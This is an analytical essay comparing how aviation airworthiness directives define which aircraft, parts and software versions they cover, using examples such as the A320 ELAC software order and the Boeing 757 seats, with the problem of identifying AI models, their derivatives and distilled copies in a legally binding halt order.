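# Identifying AI models in a binding halt order, compared with airworthiness directives

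## What a halt order must identify, and what an AI model consists of

An airworthiness directive is a legally enforceable safety rule for a named aviation product, which may be an aircraft, an engine, a propeller or an appliance (equipment such as a cabin seat or an air data computer). In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these directives. A directive may require an inspection, a repair or a limit on use, and no one may operate the product except as the directive allows. It therefore works as a halt order, a legally binding instruction to stop operating, supplying or giving access to a product, although an owner can usually end the halt by doing the required work. Governments have also issued halt orders for artificial intelligence (AI). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government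 told the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

Part 39 of the US aviation regulations, online as eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), allows the FAA to issue a directive only if it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that other products of the same type design probably have or will develop the same condition. A type design is the approved design that a manufacturer follows in building every aircraft, engine or propeller of one type. If a fitting cracks because a mechanic dropped it, repairing that one aircraft is enough. But if the fitting cracks because of its shape, every aircraft with that fitting is suspect, including those with no cracks yet, and the FAA has to reach owners it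 has never dealt with.

In one respect this reasoning suits an AI model better than an aircraft, because a fault in a model's files is present in every exact copy, while two aircraft of one type differ a little in manufacture and wear. The comparison is weaker once somebody alters a copy, because there is no approved design to check the altered version against.

### Why identification decides whether an order binds

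Under part 39, anyone who operates a product that does not meet an applicable directive breaks the law on each flight, whether or not the FAA has ever written to them. A draft of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, its guide for staff who write directives, distinguishes actual notice from constructive notice. With actual notice, a person learns of a rule directly, for instance by letter. With constructive notice, the law assumes that the public knows what the government has published in the Federal Register, its official journal. An official who sends a halt order to one company can rely on actual notice and explain any unclear wording by telephone, but a rule for everyone who holds a copy of something has to be understandable from its text alone.

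US constitutional law requires rules to be clear. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against Fox and ABC because the regulator had not given them fair notice that very brief material could break its rules. ABC and its affiliates faced fines of nearly $1.24 million for seven seconds of nudity. The Court explained that rules must be clear so that people know what is required of them and can act accordingly, and precise so that officials do not enforce them arbitrarily.

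The Court also said that a rule is vague when nobody can tell which fact the government has to prove, not merely when that fact is hard to prove. An order covering "any model trained on the outputs of model X" would be definite, even if it took experts and a year of litigation to determine whether a particular model was covered. An order against models "substantially similar to X" would be vague, because a reader could not tell whether similarity means matching test scores or matching files.

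Inspectors need to be able to check what a halt order covers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews how laws, technical standards and research papers use those two terms, and sets out criteria for a sound legal definition. Under these criteria, a decision-maker with no special training should be able to tell from the text alone whether the definition covers something, and each element of the definition should correspond to a feature that someone can observe or document.

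Aviation meets that standard largely through numbers marked on parts, and the numbers can be wrong. In an FAA directive that took effect on 17 April 2026, the unsafe condition was a failure of identification. A helicopter's main rotor head had the same part number and serial number as another one. Faulty modification instructions had left the modified part with its old serial number, so a mechanic who mixed up the two could put one into service with the other's maintenance record. The directive requires checking the numbers and giving any modified head a new identity.

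### The parts of an AI model

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of simple, connected calculating units. Training consists of showing the network examples and adjusting the strength of the connections when it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls each of these strengths a weight, the usual term. A finished model's weights are numbers stored in ordinary files, which anyone who has them can copy. The architecture specifies how to use these numbers: which units connect to which, and what operations the computer performs in what order. Sun and colleagues define an AI model as the trained weights together with the architecture needed to run them.

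Hardly anyone uses a model in that bare form. Serving software loads the weights onto specialised chips, passes requests to the model and returns its answers. The provider usually adds a system prompt, which is text placed before each user's request to steer the answers. It may also add safety classifiers, which check requests or answers and block some of them. The model and these other components together form an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, one that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

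Sun and colleagues place the system prompt outside the model because it contains no trained numbers. Filters are less clear. A list of banned words contains no trained numbers, but many classifiers are products of training, and Sun and colleagues accept that such filters may count as part of a model in some cases. They do count an adapter, a small set of extra trained numbers that a developer attaches to an existing model without changing the original weights. Under their definition, a person can therefore change a model without changing any number in the original file.

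A provider can also change how a product behaves without changing the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's published account of its safety tests, reports that the new model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on its claude.ai service, and left changes in training to future releases. Someone running the same weights without that prompt would presumably still have the problem. A provider can also change the classifiers just as fast. On 11 June 2026, two days after publishing the card, Anthropic reported that it had changed the behaviour of the safeguards that restrict Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models, while keeping the product's name the same.

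Product names are a poor guide to which weights are running. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with extra safeguards and offered Mythos 5, with relevant safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement. Conversely, a request sent to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps may be answered by an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release) when certain classifiers trigger, and the app notifies the user. As Sun and colleagues note, companies commonly call the whole bundle a "model", and the titles of their documents are inconsistent. OpenAI, for example, published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onward.

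Which component an order should name depends on where the danger is. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app rather than the underlying model, because the app's own components had led the model to produce the material. Halting the model would have needlessly stopped other apps that used it. Italy's data protection authority faced the opposite problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the model's weights may have retained information from that data, which a remedy aimed at the service would not remove.

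Aviation uses the type design to determine which products count as the same, but AI law has little equivalent. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the European Union's AI Act contains no auditable test of its own for when two high-risk systems in use at the same time are the same system, and that it mostly leaves the question to sector rules and technical standards. In one of the paper's examples, a vendor responding to an airport tender offers two face-recognition systems that use the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and far more expensive. Officials call them the same device, but the vendor disagrees. Ferrario proposes comparing the systems' purposes, the standards of proper working that apply to them (such as accuracy and robustness), and how well they meet those standards.

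That test is of limited use for drafting a halt order. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would probably count as two systems under it because their safeguards differ, but they are one model when compared by weights. Ferrario offers the test as a conceptual aid for audits and disputes, not as a validated procedure. The drafter still has to decide which kind of sameness matters. Where the technical meaning of "model" is too narrow for the purpose, Sun and colleagues sensibly advise extending the order's scope explicitly without redefining the term.

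### Hosted models, open-weight models and their descendants

With a hosted model, users send requests over the internet and the weights stay with the provider. An order to the provider can stop everyone's access at once, so long as the weights have not leaked. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and change. Its original developer can take down the download page, but copies remain on other people's machines, and each holder of a copy is an operator in the same sense as an airline. An order to those holders would depend on constructive notice.

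People who have the weights can make new models from them, and there are several common ways of doing so.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of data. A hospital group might train a general-purpose model on many radiological images so that it reads scans better. Fine-tuning changes some or all of the model's weights, usually by small amounts.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding numbers. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the guide to a large website where developers publish models, gives the example of a model merged from InfinityRP-v1-7B and mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4. An order that named only one of those two models would leave it unclear whether the merged model was also covered.

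Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, like rounding prices to the nearest dollar. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version runs on cheaper machines, with some loss of quality. Hugging Face suggests that developers publish quantised versions on separate pages for users with limited computing power, so one model may appear in several places, in files with no content in common.

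A model made by any of these methods is a derivative, because it comes from altering another model's weights. In distillation, a developer instead trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, and the student need not contain any of the teacher's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reasoning text generated by its R1 model to train other models, including DeepSeek-V3. Since distillation requires only outputs, it also works on hosted models whose weights never leave the provider. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way on as few as 1,000 examples. Hugging Face's page lists four relationships between a model and its base (fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised version), but not distillation.

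### What an order can aim at, and the two errors

An order to halt an AI model can target a named version, a set of weights, derivatives of those weights, distilled copies, or a combination of these. Each of these four targets can leave out a dangerous product or include a harmless one.

| Object of the order | A dangerous product it could miss | A harmless product it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Named version | The same weights under another product name | A later service that keeps the name after the provider has fixed the fault |
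| Set of weights | A quantised copy, in which the stored numbers differ | The same weights behind safeguards that block the dangerous use |
| Derivatives | A distilled copy that shares no weights with the original | A fine-tuned version whose developer has trained the dangerous ability out |
| Distilled copies | A model that acquired the same ability independently | A small student model trained on innocuous answers |

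Aviation regulators make both errors, even with part numbers to work from. The European regulator, EASA, issued an emergency directive on bearings in a helicopter's rotor mechanism, then replaced it in January 2025 after the manufacturer extended the list of affected parts to all serial numbers (FAA, 2026). The first directive had left out parts that turned out to need inspection. An FAA directive that took effect on 13 January 2026 kept the requirements of one from 2017 but added some aircraft and removed others.

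Regulators could make those corrections because they could still count the parts while they revised their lists. A hosted model also allows corrections, because the provider can restore a service that an order stopped by mistake or withdraw one that the order missed. With an open-weight model, an order that is too narrow is harder to correct than one that is too broad. Officials can lift an overly broad order with one announcement, but by the time they widen a narrow one, people may have copied, altered and renamed the model many times.

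## Reading the applicability statement of an airworthiness directive

The applicability statement of an airworthiness directive defines which products the directive covers. In US directives it is paragraph (c), after the effective date and the numbers of any earlier directives that the new one replaces or affects. Later paragraphs describe the danger, the required work and the deadlines. In *The Anatomy of an AD*, an article for aircraft mechanics, Hertzler (2004) advises readers to use the applicability statement, not the later instructions, to decide whether a directive applies.

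Chapter 7 of the FAA's draft *Airworthiness Directives Manual* explains how staff should write the applicability statement. The draft, revision D, has no date on its cover and lists its effective date as "TBD". Revision C, issued on 17 May 2010, remains the official edition until the FAA finalises revision D.

### Makers, models and serial numbers

An applicability statement starts with the name of the design approval holder, the company that holds the FAA's approval for the design. For a complete aircraft, this is the type certificate holder. Companies buy and sell type certificates, so the current holder's name may differ from the one on the aircraft. The manual's examples therefore add the previous holder's name in brackets, as in "Textron Aviation Inc. (Type Certificate previously held by Beechcraft Corporation)". Without it, the owner of an old Beechcraft might ignore a directive that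 names only Textron.

The drafter must also decide which product to name. The directive names the appliance if the appliance is itself the hazard, for instance because it can catch fire, but names the aircraft if the hazard comes from installing the appliance in a particular aircraft.

The simplest applicability statement names only a model. In one of the manual's examples, the directive applies to Robinson Helicopter Company Model R44 helicopters. It gives no serial numbers, so it covers every Model R44, and an owner needs to know only the model to tell whether it applies. The model name must be exact. Robinson also makes a Model R44 II, which the FAA treats as a separate model, so a directive meant for both has to name both. ARSA's *Final Documents/Your Two Cents* (2025), a repair-station association's list of new aviation rules for December 2025, includes a proposal in which the FAA changed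 a model name from CIRRUS to STANDARD CIRRUS throughout.

If only some aircraft of a model have the fault, the drafter adds serial numbers. A serial number marks one individual item, whereas a part number marks a design that many items share. The manual's example for the Beechcraft 1900, a small airliner, covers one single airplane and four ranges, each with its own letters:

| Model | Letters | First number | Last number |
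|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | UA | 3 | 3 |
| 1900C | UB | 1 | 74 |
| 1900C | UC | 1 | 174 |
| 1900C | UD | 1 | 6 |
| 1900D | UE | 1 | 439 |

The letters are part of the serial number, so UB-5 and UC-5 are different airplanes. If Beechcraft used every number in these ranges, the table covers 694 airplanes. A clerk with no engineering knowledge could check in seconds whether a given airplane is covered.

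Serial number ranges include both end points. The manual's sample wording, "S/N 12340 through S/N 12345 inclusive", covers six aircraft. Drafters can also exclude aircraft from a range. A 1989 directive that Hertzler reproduces lists Beech Model B200 airplanes BB-1246 through BB-1285 except BB-1272, 39 airplanes in all. A 2004 FAA directive on the Dassault Falcon 900EX covers serial numbers 1 through 60 except for some of those airplanes.

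The last serial number in a range is harder to set while the factory is still building the aircraft, because the unsafe design may go into airplanes that have not been built yet. The manual tells the FAA's safety engineer to find out from the manufacturer when the production run will end, or when an improvement will remove the fault, and then to state the complete range, so the last number is a forecast. For example, a manufacturer might promise a redesigned fitting from serial number 146 onward, and the FAA might write "001 through 145". If the new fittings arrive late and two more airplanes leave the factory with the old ones, the range will omit two unsafe airplanes. The manual therefore also tells staff to make sure that production ends as the manufacturer said it would.

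Production can also leave a parts list incomplete. In December 2025, according to ARSA, the FAA proposed to replace a 2020 directive on Diamond airplanes after reports that additional affected parts had been installed in the DA 40 NG model during production. If an AI developer releases new versions every few weeks, the drafter of a halt order would have even less time to find out which version is the last one with the fault.

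Most applicability statements for aircraft include the phrase "certificated in any category". The FAA approves designs in categories such as transport, normal, restricted and acrobatic, and issues an airworthiness certificate to each aircraft. The phrase stops an owner from arguing that a directive does not apply to an aircraft because it flies under an unusual certificate. If the fault does not affect a category, the drafter excludes that category in the statement. The manual's example covers Aerotek II Models B-1 and B-1A in any category except restricted, which is for special jobs such as crop spraying.

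Drafters also list military names, because an engine built for an army helicopter may still have its military designation after a civilian buys it. The manual's example for a family of Honeywell helicopter engines includes both civil models, such as the T5313B, and former military ones, such as the T53-L-13B. If a statement gave only the civil names, owners could dispute whether it covered engines with military designations. The same problem would arise if an order named only Claude Fable 5 and not Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights.

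### Parts, appliances and lists from service bulletins

Aircraft serial numbers are of little use when the fault is in a part that owners can replace. The manual's example concerns passenger windows that NORDAM made under a parts manufacturer approval, which is FAA permission to produce replacement parts for a certified aircraft. The statement covers certain Embraer airplanes, but only those with a NORDAM window with part number P00038-3. The directive may apply to only one of two airplanes with consecutive serial numbers, depending on which windows their owners bought.

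An applicability statement can also cover only aircraft altered under a particular supplemental type certificate, which is an approval to change an existing design. For example, the manual lists several Airbus Helicopters models, including the AS350B3, "modified by Supplemental Type Certificate (STC) SR00831LA". Altering a product later does not usually exempt it from a directive, because section 39.15 of the aviation regulations keeps the directive in force on altered products.

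A sound aircraft may later receive a faulty part, so many directives, including several on ARSA's December list, forbid anyone to install the part. A directive can also cover a whole series of aircraft and specify in its instructions what each group needs. The 1989 Beech directive applies to all 90, 200 and 300 series airplanes. Owners of airplanes in certain serial ranges had to inspect the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll an airplane, for foam that might make them flutter. All other owners had to check their records for any aileron replaced since 1 January 1985 and make the same inspection if they found one.

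For an appliance, the statement covers the appliance wherever it is. The manual's example covers two series of cabin attendant seats from Sicma Aero Seat, "all part and serial numbers", and lists them as "installed on, but not limited to," the Airbus A319, A320 and A321. The aircraft list helps owners find the seats but does not limit the directive, which also applies to identical seats in another manufacturer's airplane. Hertzler warns that appliance directives are just as mandatory as others but usually harder to match. An owner who searches by aircraft model can miss a directive filed under the seat manufacturer's name.

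Some statements refer to another document for the list. This is usually a service bulletin, in which a manufacturer describes a problem and how to fix it. One of the manual's examples covers Boeing 757-200 airplanes "as identified in" a Boeing bulletin dated 24 March 2005. The FAA makes a bulletin binding through incorporation by reference, which gives the cited text the same force as if it were printed in the directive. The drafter must give the bulletin's number, title and date.

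The Federal Register's rules forbid the drafter from adding "or later FAA-approved revision" to the bulletin citation. If the manufacturer revises the bulletin, the FAA can accept the new version as an alternative way to comply, but the published rule still refers to the old one. This keeps a private company from widening a public rule by editing its own document. Any mistake in the list also remains until the FAA replaces the rule.

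A 2025 directive combines several of these forms. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Thommen Aircraft Equipment AG Digital Air Data Computers* (2025) concerns a Swiss company's computers that supply flight data to the crew, some of which stopped working below −20 degrees Celsius. A computer counts as an affected part if it passes two tests:

- its part number fits one of four patterns, such as AC32.10.21.10.XX, where XX stands for any letters or digits;
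- its serial number appears in an appendix to Thommen's service bulletin of 31 August 2023.

The pattern covers minor variants without naming each one, and the serial-number list excludes unaffected units. The statement then lists aircraft from 13 type certificate holders that may have the computer, again with the words "but not limited to". An owner can find out whether the directive applies by reading two numbers on the computer and looking up one of them, without testing how the computer behaves in the cold.

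### What makes the fields reliable

A serial-number range is useful only if the number on the aircraft is correct. Several bodies of aviation law outside the directive help ensure that it is.

Model names come from the type certificate data sheet, which is part of every type certificate under section 21.41 of the aviation regulations. This public document lists each approved model with its engines, weight limits and other basic facts, and often the eligible serial numbers. A manufacturer can market an airplane under a different name. In a notice on ARSA's list, for example, the FAA explains that the Boeing 737 MAX comprises Models 737-7, 737-8, 737-8200, 737-9 and 737-10. Directives use these official designations, so a new marketing name doesn't change which airplanes they cover.

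Part 45 of the regulations requires an aircraft manufacturer to attach a fireproof plate showing the builder's name, the model, the serial number and the numbers of any type and production certificates. The plate must be attached so that it is unlikely to come off in normal service or be lost in an accident, and on most aircraft it must be legible to a person on the ground. Engine and propeller manufacturers must also mark their products. Under section 45.13, nobody may remove, change or add this identification without FAA approval, apart from a narrow exception for maintenance. A mechanic who removes a plate during maintenance may not put it on another aircraft.

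The rules for parts are less strict. A company with a parts manufacturer approval marks each part with its name or symbol, the part number and the letters "FAA-PMA". Critical parts, which have a mandatory replacement time or inspection interval, also need a serial number, but many other parts do not. If a part is too small to mark, the manufacturer may put the information on a tag or the container, either of which may later be separated from the part.

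Two parts can have the same serial number, as the two helicopter rotor heads did, but aviation regulators can order owners to correct the numbers. US law has no equivalent of part 45 for AI models, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can immediately rename the files.

The FAA's public registry links each marked aircraft to its owner and records its manufacturer, model and serial number. With few exceptions, US law forbids anyone to operate an unregistered civil aircraft. According to the FAA's manual, only operators of US-registered aircraft must comply with a directive, so the registry also shows which aircraft can be subject to one. The FAA can use it to estimate how many aircraft a directive affects and what compliance will cost. There is no comparable public registry for seats, windows or computers.

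Under the manual, staff should not withdraw a directive just because the register contains no aircraft it covers or a manufacturer reports that every owner has complied. The unsafe design is still approved, and a later owner could undo the modification. A halt order for an open-weight model would need the same rule, because no official could be sure that every copy was gone.

Maintenance records show what is inside each aircraft. Section 91.417, which Hertzler quotes, requires the owner or operator to keep a record of the current status of every applicable directive, including its number, its revision date and the method of compliance. For recurring work, the record must also show when the next action is due. If the need for work depends on whether a particular part is installed, the manual lets an owner check the records instead of opening up the aircraft, as long as the records positively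 identify the part number.

### How applicability goes wrong

Hertzler begins the article by complaining that applicability can mean different things to different people. Hertzler attributes this to the number of people who write directives, each with their own approach, and to the variety of hazards they have to describe. The manual's standard wording should reduce inconsistency between writers, but it cannot guarantee that a list is complete.

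The scope of airworthiness directives changes routinely. Of the 30 final directives on ARSA's list for December 2025, six add aircraft to an earlier directive, remove some, or do both, and a seventh adds part numbers that an earlier directive had left out. The scope can also change more than once. For example, a proposal on Airbus galleys would change a list of affected parts that the FAA had already revised in 2024.

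Under the manual, the FAA can fix a published directive in two ways. If the change doesn't affect compliance, such as a corrected telephone number, the FAA can issue a correction, and the directive keeps its number. For a final rule, the correction must appear before the effective date. Otherwise the FAA has to supersede the directive, which means replacing it with a new one under a new number. Adding a part number or widening the applicability always requires superseding the directive.

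Correcting a mistyped part number does too, if the mistyped number belongs to a real part, presumably because the published rule would then cover the wrong item. When a new directive adds products, the drafter must not give them the old compliance dates, which may already have passed.

The Thommen directive needed only a correction, for three typing errors in its table of aircraft, including "A10A" for the Leonardo A109A. The FAA published the correction on 6 May 2025, nine days before the directive took effect. The FAA judged that the errors did not affect compliance, because the table listed only some of the aircraft that might have the computer. If the directive had applied only to the aircraft listed, the same kind of error could have left out a whole model.

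A more serious omission concerned the pilots' seats in the Boeing 757-200. In December 2018 the FAA issued a directive after reports that seats had moved without a command from the pilot, which could make the airplane harder to control. The directive correctly covered every 757-200, but it required a check of a control cable only on seats with certain part numbers. Boeing and the seat supplier, Ipeco, later found that they had inadvertently omitted some part numbers from the service information behind the directive. An airline with a seat whose number was omitted could have obeyed the directive in full without ever checking the cable.

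Boeing revised its bulletins on 12 June 2023, but the FAA did not propose replacing that directive until 31 March 2025 (*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2025). The new directive took effect on 2 January 2026, seven years after the FAA issued the original. The FAA estimated that the added work of identifying the part numbers would take only an hour and cost $85 per airplane, or $41,140 for the 484 airplanes on the US register.

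Boeing's revised bulletins cover only airplanes with certain line numbers, which show their place in the production sequence, but the FAA kept every 757-200 in the applicability statement. The seats are rotable parts, meaning that an airline can remove one, have it overhauled and install it in a different airplane. An airplane that left the factory with good seats could therefore acquire a bad one. This is a sensible reason to draft broadly, and the burden on an owner with the right seats is small, since checking the records may be enough. A broad order that shut down every product until its owner proved it harmless would be much harder to justify.

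Other seat directives had the same defect. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) added "previously omitted part numbers" to a 2019 directive on the Boeing 777, and another FAA directive, effective 19 March 2025, did the same for a second 2019 directive. Several binding rules had evidently repeated omissions in manufacturers' lists.

Public comments exposed more problems in the 757 proposal, according to the FAA's final rule, also titled *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025). One paragraph exempted seats that met certain conditions. Delta Air Lines pointed out that it could refer either to seats now installed in an airplane or to seats modified earlier, and the FAA limited it to installed seats. Boeing asked the FAA to clarify that doing the work in one of two bulletins did not exempt an airline from doing the work in the other,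 since each addressed a different fault. Both companies also noticed that a table cited a 777 bulletin three times where it should have cited one for the 757. The FAA fixed all of these problems before the rule took effect. An official who has to issue a halt order overnight would not have outside companies checking the draft.

An error like the one Boeing raised got into a final rule for the Boeing 767. A directive that the FAA published on 4 February 2025 excused owners from two sets of actions if a seat met the conditions in any row of a table. The FAA later acknowledged that it had done this inadvertently. That directive had replaced one from 2019 (FAA, 2025), and the agency proposed a third version on 6 August 2025.

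## How directives treat software versions, modified aircraft and copied parts

On 28 November 2025 EASA ordered airlines to stop flying certain Airbus A320-family airplanes until they had replaced one version of a computer's software. Of the directives discussed here, this one is the closest to a halt order against a version of an AI model, because the same computer can be safe or dangerous depending on which software it runs.

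### The A320 computer directive

An A320 had pitched its nose down without a command. The autopilot stayed engaged, the airplane briefly lost a little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which controls the airplane's pitch through the elevators and its roll through the ailerons. Airbus reported in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines dated the same day as the directive, that one type of this computer, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. Earlier ELAC B software did not have the problem, and neither did any software for another type, the ELAC E. In the worst case, the fault could move the elevators far enough to overload the airplane's structure.

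EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) applies to "all serial numbers" of 41 A319, A320 and A321 models and divides the airplanes into two groups. Group 1 consists of airplanes that have an L104 computer and are in one of the configurations listed in the Airbus alert. Airlines had to install version L103+ on these airplanes before their next flight after 23:59 UTC on 29 November, although they could first fly them up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop. All other airplanes are in Group 2 and needed no work, but nobody may modify one into a Group 1 airplane.

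The US version of the rule is the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). The FAA estimated that it covered 2,007 airplanes on the US register, including about 550 in Group 1. Labour would take three hours and cost $255 per airplane, or $140,250 for Group 1. The US list has 40 models instead of 41 because the A320-215 has no US certificate. Worldwide, about 6,000 airplanes needed the change, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025).

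Almost three-quarters of the US airplanes that the directive covers therefore had nothing to fix. The long list is still useful because airlines can move these computers between airplanes, just as they can move the Boeing 757 seats.

The configurations matter because Airbus treated L104 as dangerous only on some airplanes. It listed every newer "neo" airplane with L104, but listed older ones only if they had sharklets, which are upturned wingtips, or a particular setting of the load alleviation function, which reduces stress on the wings. Older airplanes with neither feature could keep flying with L104. EASA prohibited a combination of software and airframe, so an airline could break the directive by adding sharklets to an older airplane with L104.

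### How a software upload changes a part number

A mechanic can tell which software version an elevator aileron computer (ELAC) has from its part number. Four part numbers are relevant because only some ELACs accept new software by upload.

| Type of ELAC B | With L104 (affected) | With L103+ (serviceable) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts uploads | 3945129118 | 3945129117 |
| Does not accept uploads | 3945128224 | 3945128223 |

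Under the Airbus instructions, a mechanic doing an upload first checks the computer's identification. If it shows 3945129118, the computer has L104. The mechanic opens a circuit breaker, uploads the L103+ software, which has its own part number (3945120117), and checks the identification again to confirm the change. The same box is now part number 3945129117. The mechanic then repeats the procedure on the second of the airplane's two ELACs. If the computer or the airplane cannot handle uploads, the mechanic replaces both computers with ones that already have L103+.

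The part number thus changes with the software even though the hardware stays the same, so an inspector can check compliance without knowing anything about solar flares. This works only if someone has assigned a new number to each version, and nobody had done that for the modified rotor head in the FAA helicopter directive.

ch-aviation reported that the software fix essentially reversed a recent update. The older version was the safe one, so a directive telling airlines to install the latest version would have kept the fault in service. Airbus also planned to amend its out-of-date parts catalogue within a week of the directive, and told airlines to disregard the catalogue's restrictions on interchanging these computers until it did.

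### What EASA changed in July 2026

The November directive defines an affected computer as "ELAC B L104" and a serviceable one as "ELAC B L103+", and includes none of the part numbers in the table. Those part numbers and the list of configurations were in the Airbus alert, which Airbus marks as confidential and proprietary, so a reader could not tell from the directive alone whether an airplane was in Group 1. This was probably no obstacle for airlines, which routinely receive such alerts. The FAA incorporated the alert into its rule by reference and made it available in the public docket.

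The alert also changed while airlines were acting on it. Airbus published the original and a first revision on 28 November, then a second revision on 29 November. EASA cited the original and accepted later revisions for compliance. The FAA cited revision 01 in its own definition of Group 1. Airbus had revised the alert to clarify which configurations were affected, so for a time the exact boundary of Group 1 could depend on which edition a reader had.

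EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency text. EASA published a draft in April, took comments for two weeks and issued the final version on 8 July. The new directive defines an affected ELAC by the two L104 part numbers. It also lists the certified models covered by the marketing names "CEO" (current engine option) and "NEO" (new engine option). The Airbus alert had used looser names such as "A320-200 CEO", which is not a model in the directive's applicability statement.

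The July text widened the definition of a serviceable ELAC. In November only the L103+ qualified, even though Airbus had already reported that the ELAC E did not have the fault. An airline that wanted to install anything else would have needed EASA to approve an alternative. The July definition covers the two L103+ part numbers "or any subsequent ELAC" that Airbus's instructions allow on the airplane and that is not an affected ELAC.

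EASA therefore prohibits a fixed list of parts and lets the range of acceptable replacements grow. Airbus can introduce a better computer without waiting for another directive, and airlines still know which two part numbers they may not use. However, a later version with the same fault would count as serviceable until EASA added its number to the list. EASA can accept that risk more easily because Airbus may issue installation instructions only under an official design approval.

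The July directive also redefined Group 1. Under the November text, an airplane was in the group if it had an affected computer installed, so on a literal reading it left the group as soon as a mechanic replaced the computer. Under the July text, Group 1 consists of the airplanes that had an affected configuration on 29 November 2025. An airplane now stays in the group after its computer is replaced, and its operator must still observe the ban on reinstalling L104 and amend the flight manual.

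This correction introduced a small mistake. The directive still forbids anyone to modify a Group 2 airplane "into a Group 1 aeroplane". But membership of Group 1 now depends on an airplane's configuration on a past date, which no later modification can change, so the ban, read literally, prohibits nothing. EASA clearly means that nobody may create an affected configuration, and an airline would be unwise to argue otherwise, but the wording went through a public consultation unchanged.

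### Modified aircraft

Under section 39.15, a directive still applies after an owner alters an aircraft, even if the alteration is in the area the directive addresses. If the change affects the owner's ability to do the required work, section 39.17 says the owner must ask the FAA to approve an alternative method of compliance. The request should propose specific actions to address the unsafe condition, unless the owner can show that the change has already eliminated it.

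The FAA used to print similar provisions as a note in most individual directives. In January 2001 it proposed moving them into part 39, the regulation now on eCFR, because users had complained that the standard wording distracted them from the safety problem. Under the proposal, anyone could suggest another method or a different deadline if it gave an acceptable level of safety.

Suppose a directive requires owners to inspect a bracket for cracks, and one owner has already replaced that bracket with a thicker one of a different shape. The prescribed inspection may no longer make sense. The thicker bracket may have removed the danger, but it may also have shifted the load to a neighbouring part that nobody is inspecting. Under section 39.17, the owner cannot decide alone that the directive no longer applies.

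Some people in aviation found the rule burdensome. A member of an advisory committee had asked whether a directive needs to address "impossibilities", such as an instruction to modify parts that an earlier alteration had removed. The FAA's *Proposed Airworthiness Directive Legal Interpretation* (2011), a draft interpretation of its rules on directives, began its reply with section 39.15. AIN's *FAA Interpretation Outlines Onerous AD* (2011) singled out this exchange as the most worrisome part of the draft, presumably because owners might have to get permission to skip impossible work.

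A directive can cover an aircraft or engine without requiring new work on it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Turbomeca Arriel 1 Series Turboshaft Engines* (2007) required a one-time check of about 790 US helicopter engines for fuel leaks. The company NorthStar Trekking objected that the directive was unnecessary because the maintenance manual already included the manufacturer's five-year-old bulletin. The FAA kept the engines covered but accepted any inspection done under the bulletin during those five years.

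The protection in section 39.15 depends on the directive's applicability statement. If a directive names every airplane of a model, altering an airplane does not exempt it. If it names only airplanes with a certain part installed, as the directive on NORDAM's replacement windows does, it does not apply to an airplane whose owner removed that part beforehand. Someone drafting a halt order would also have to choose between naming a product regardless of its condition and naming only products with a particular feature.

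### Parts made by other companies

A company that seeks a parts manufacturer approval (PMA) for a replacement part can justify its design in two ways, according to the FAA's *Parts Manufacturer Approval (PMA)*. It can show that the part is identical to one in the approved aircraft design, with a licence agreement as evidence. Otherwise it must show through tests and computations that the part meets the airworthiness standards.

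A copied part of identical design has any fault that is in the original design. A copy that qualified through tests may have the fault too, for example if its maker measured the original and reproduced its shape. But a directive that lists only the original manufacturer's part numbers does not cover a copy that has its own maker's number.

The EASA directive on the A320 deals with this possibility only by inviting reports. A closing remark, also in the November version, says that people can report similar defects in parts the directive does not cover, including parts made under an FAA PMA. A report might lead to another directive, but the remark does not stop anyone from flying with a defective copy. A drafter could go further and cover "part number X and any part approved as a replacement for it". That wording would be definite as long as inspectors could look up each approved replacement.

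A copied part can have a defect that the original lacks. Flying's *Superior Air Parts Responds to Crankshaft NPRM* describes a proposed directive on 115 Superior Air Parts crankshafts that one vendor produced between 2012 and 2014. They can replace the originals in certain Lycoming engines. Several had failed in service, causing engines to lose power and pilots to make emergency landings. The FAA attributed the failures to fatigue cracks from an "excessive residual white layer", which formed during manufacture. Lycoming's own crankshafts did not have this defect, so a directive that treated the originals and the replacements as one product would have removed sound parts from service.

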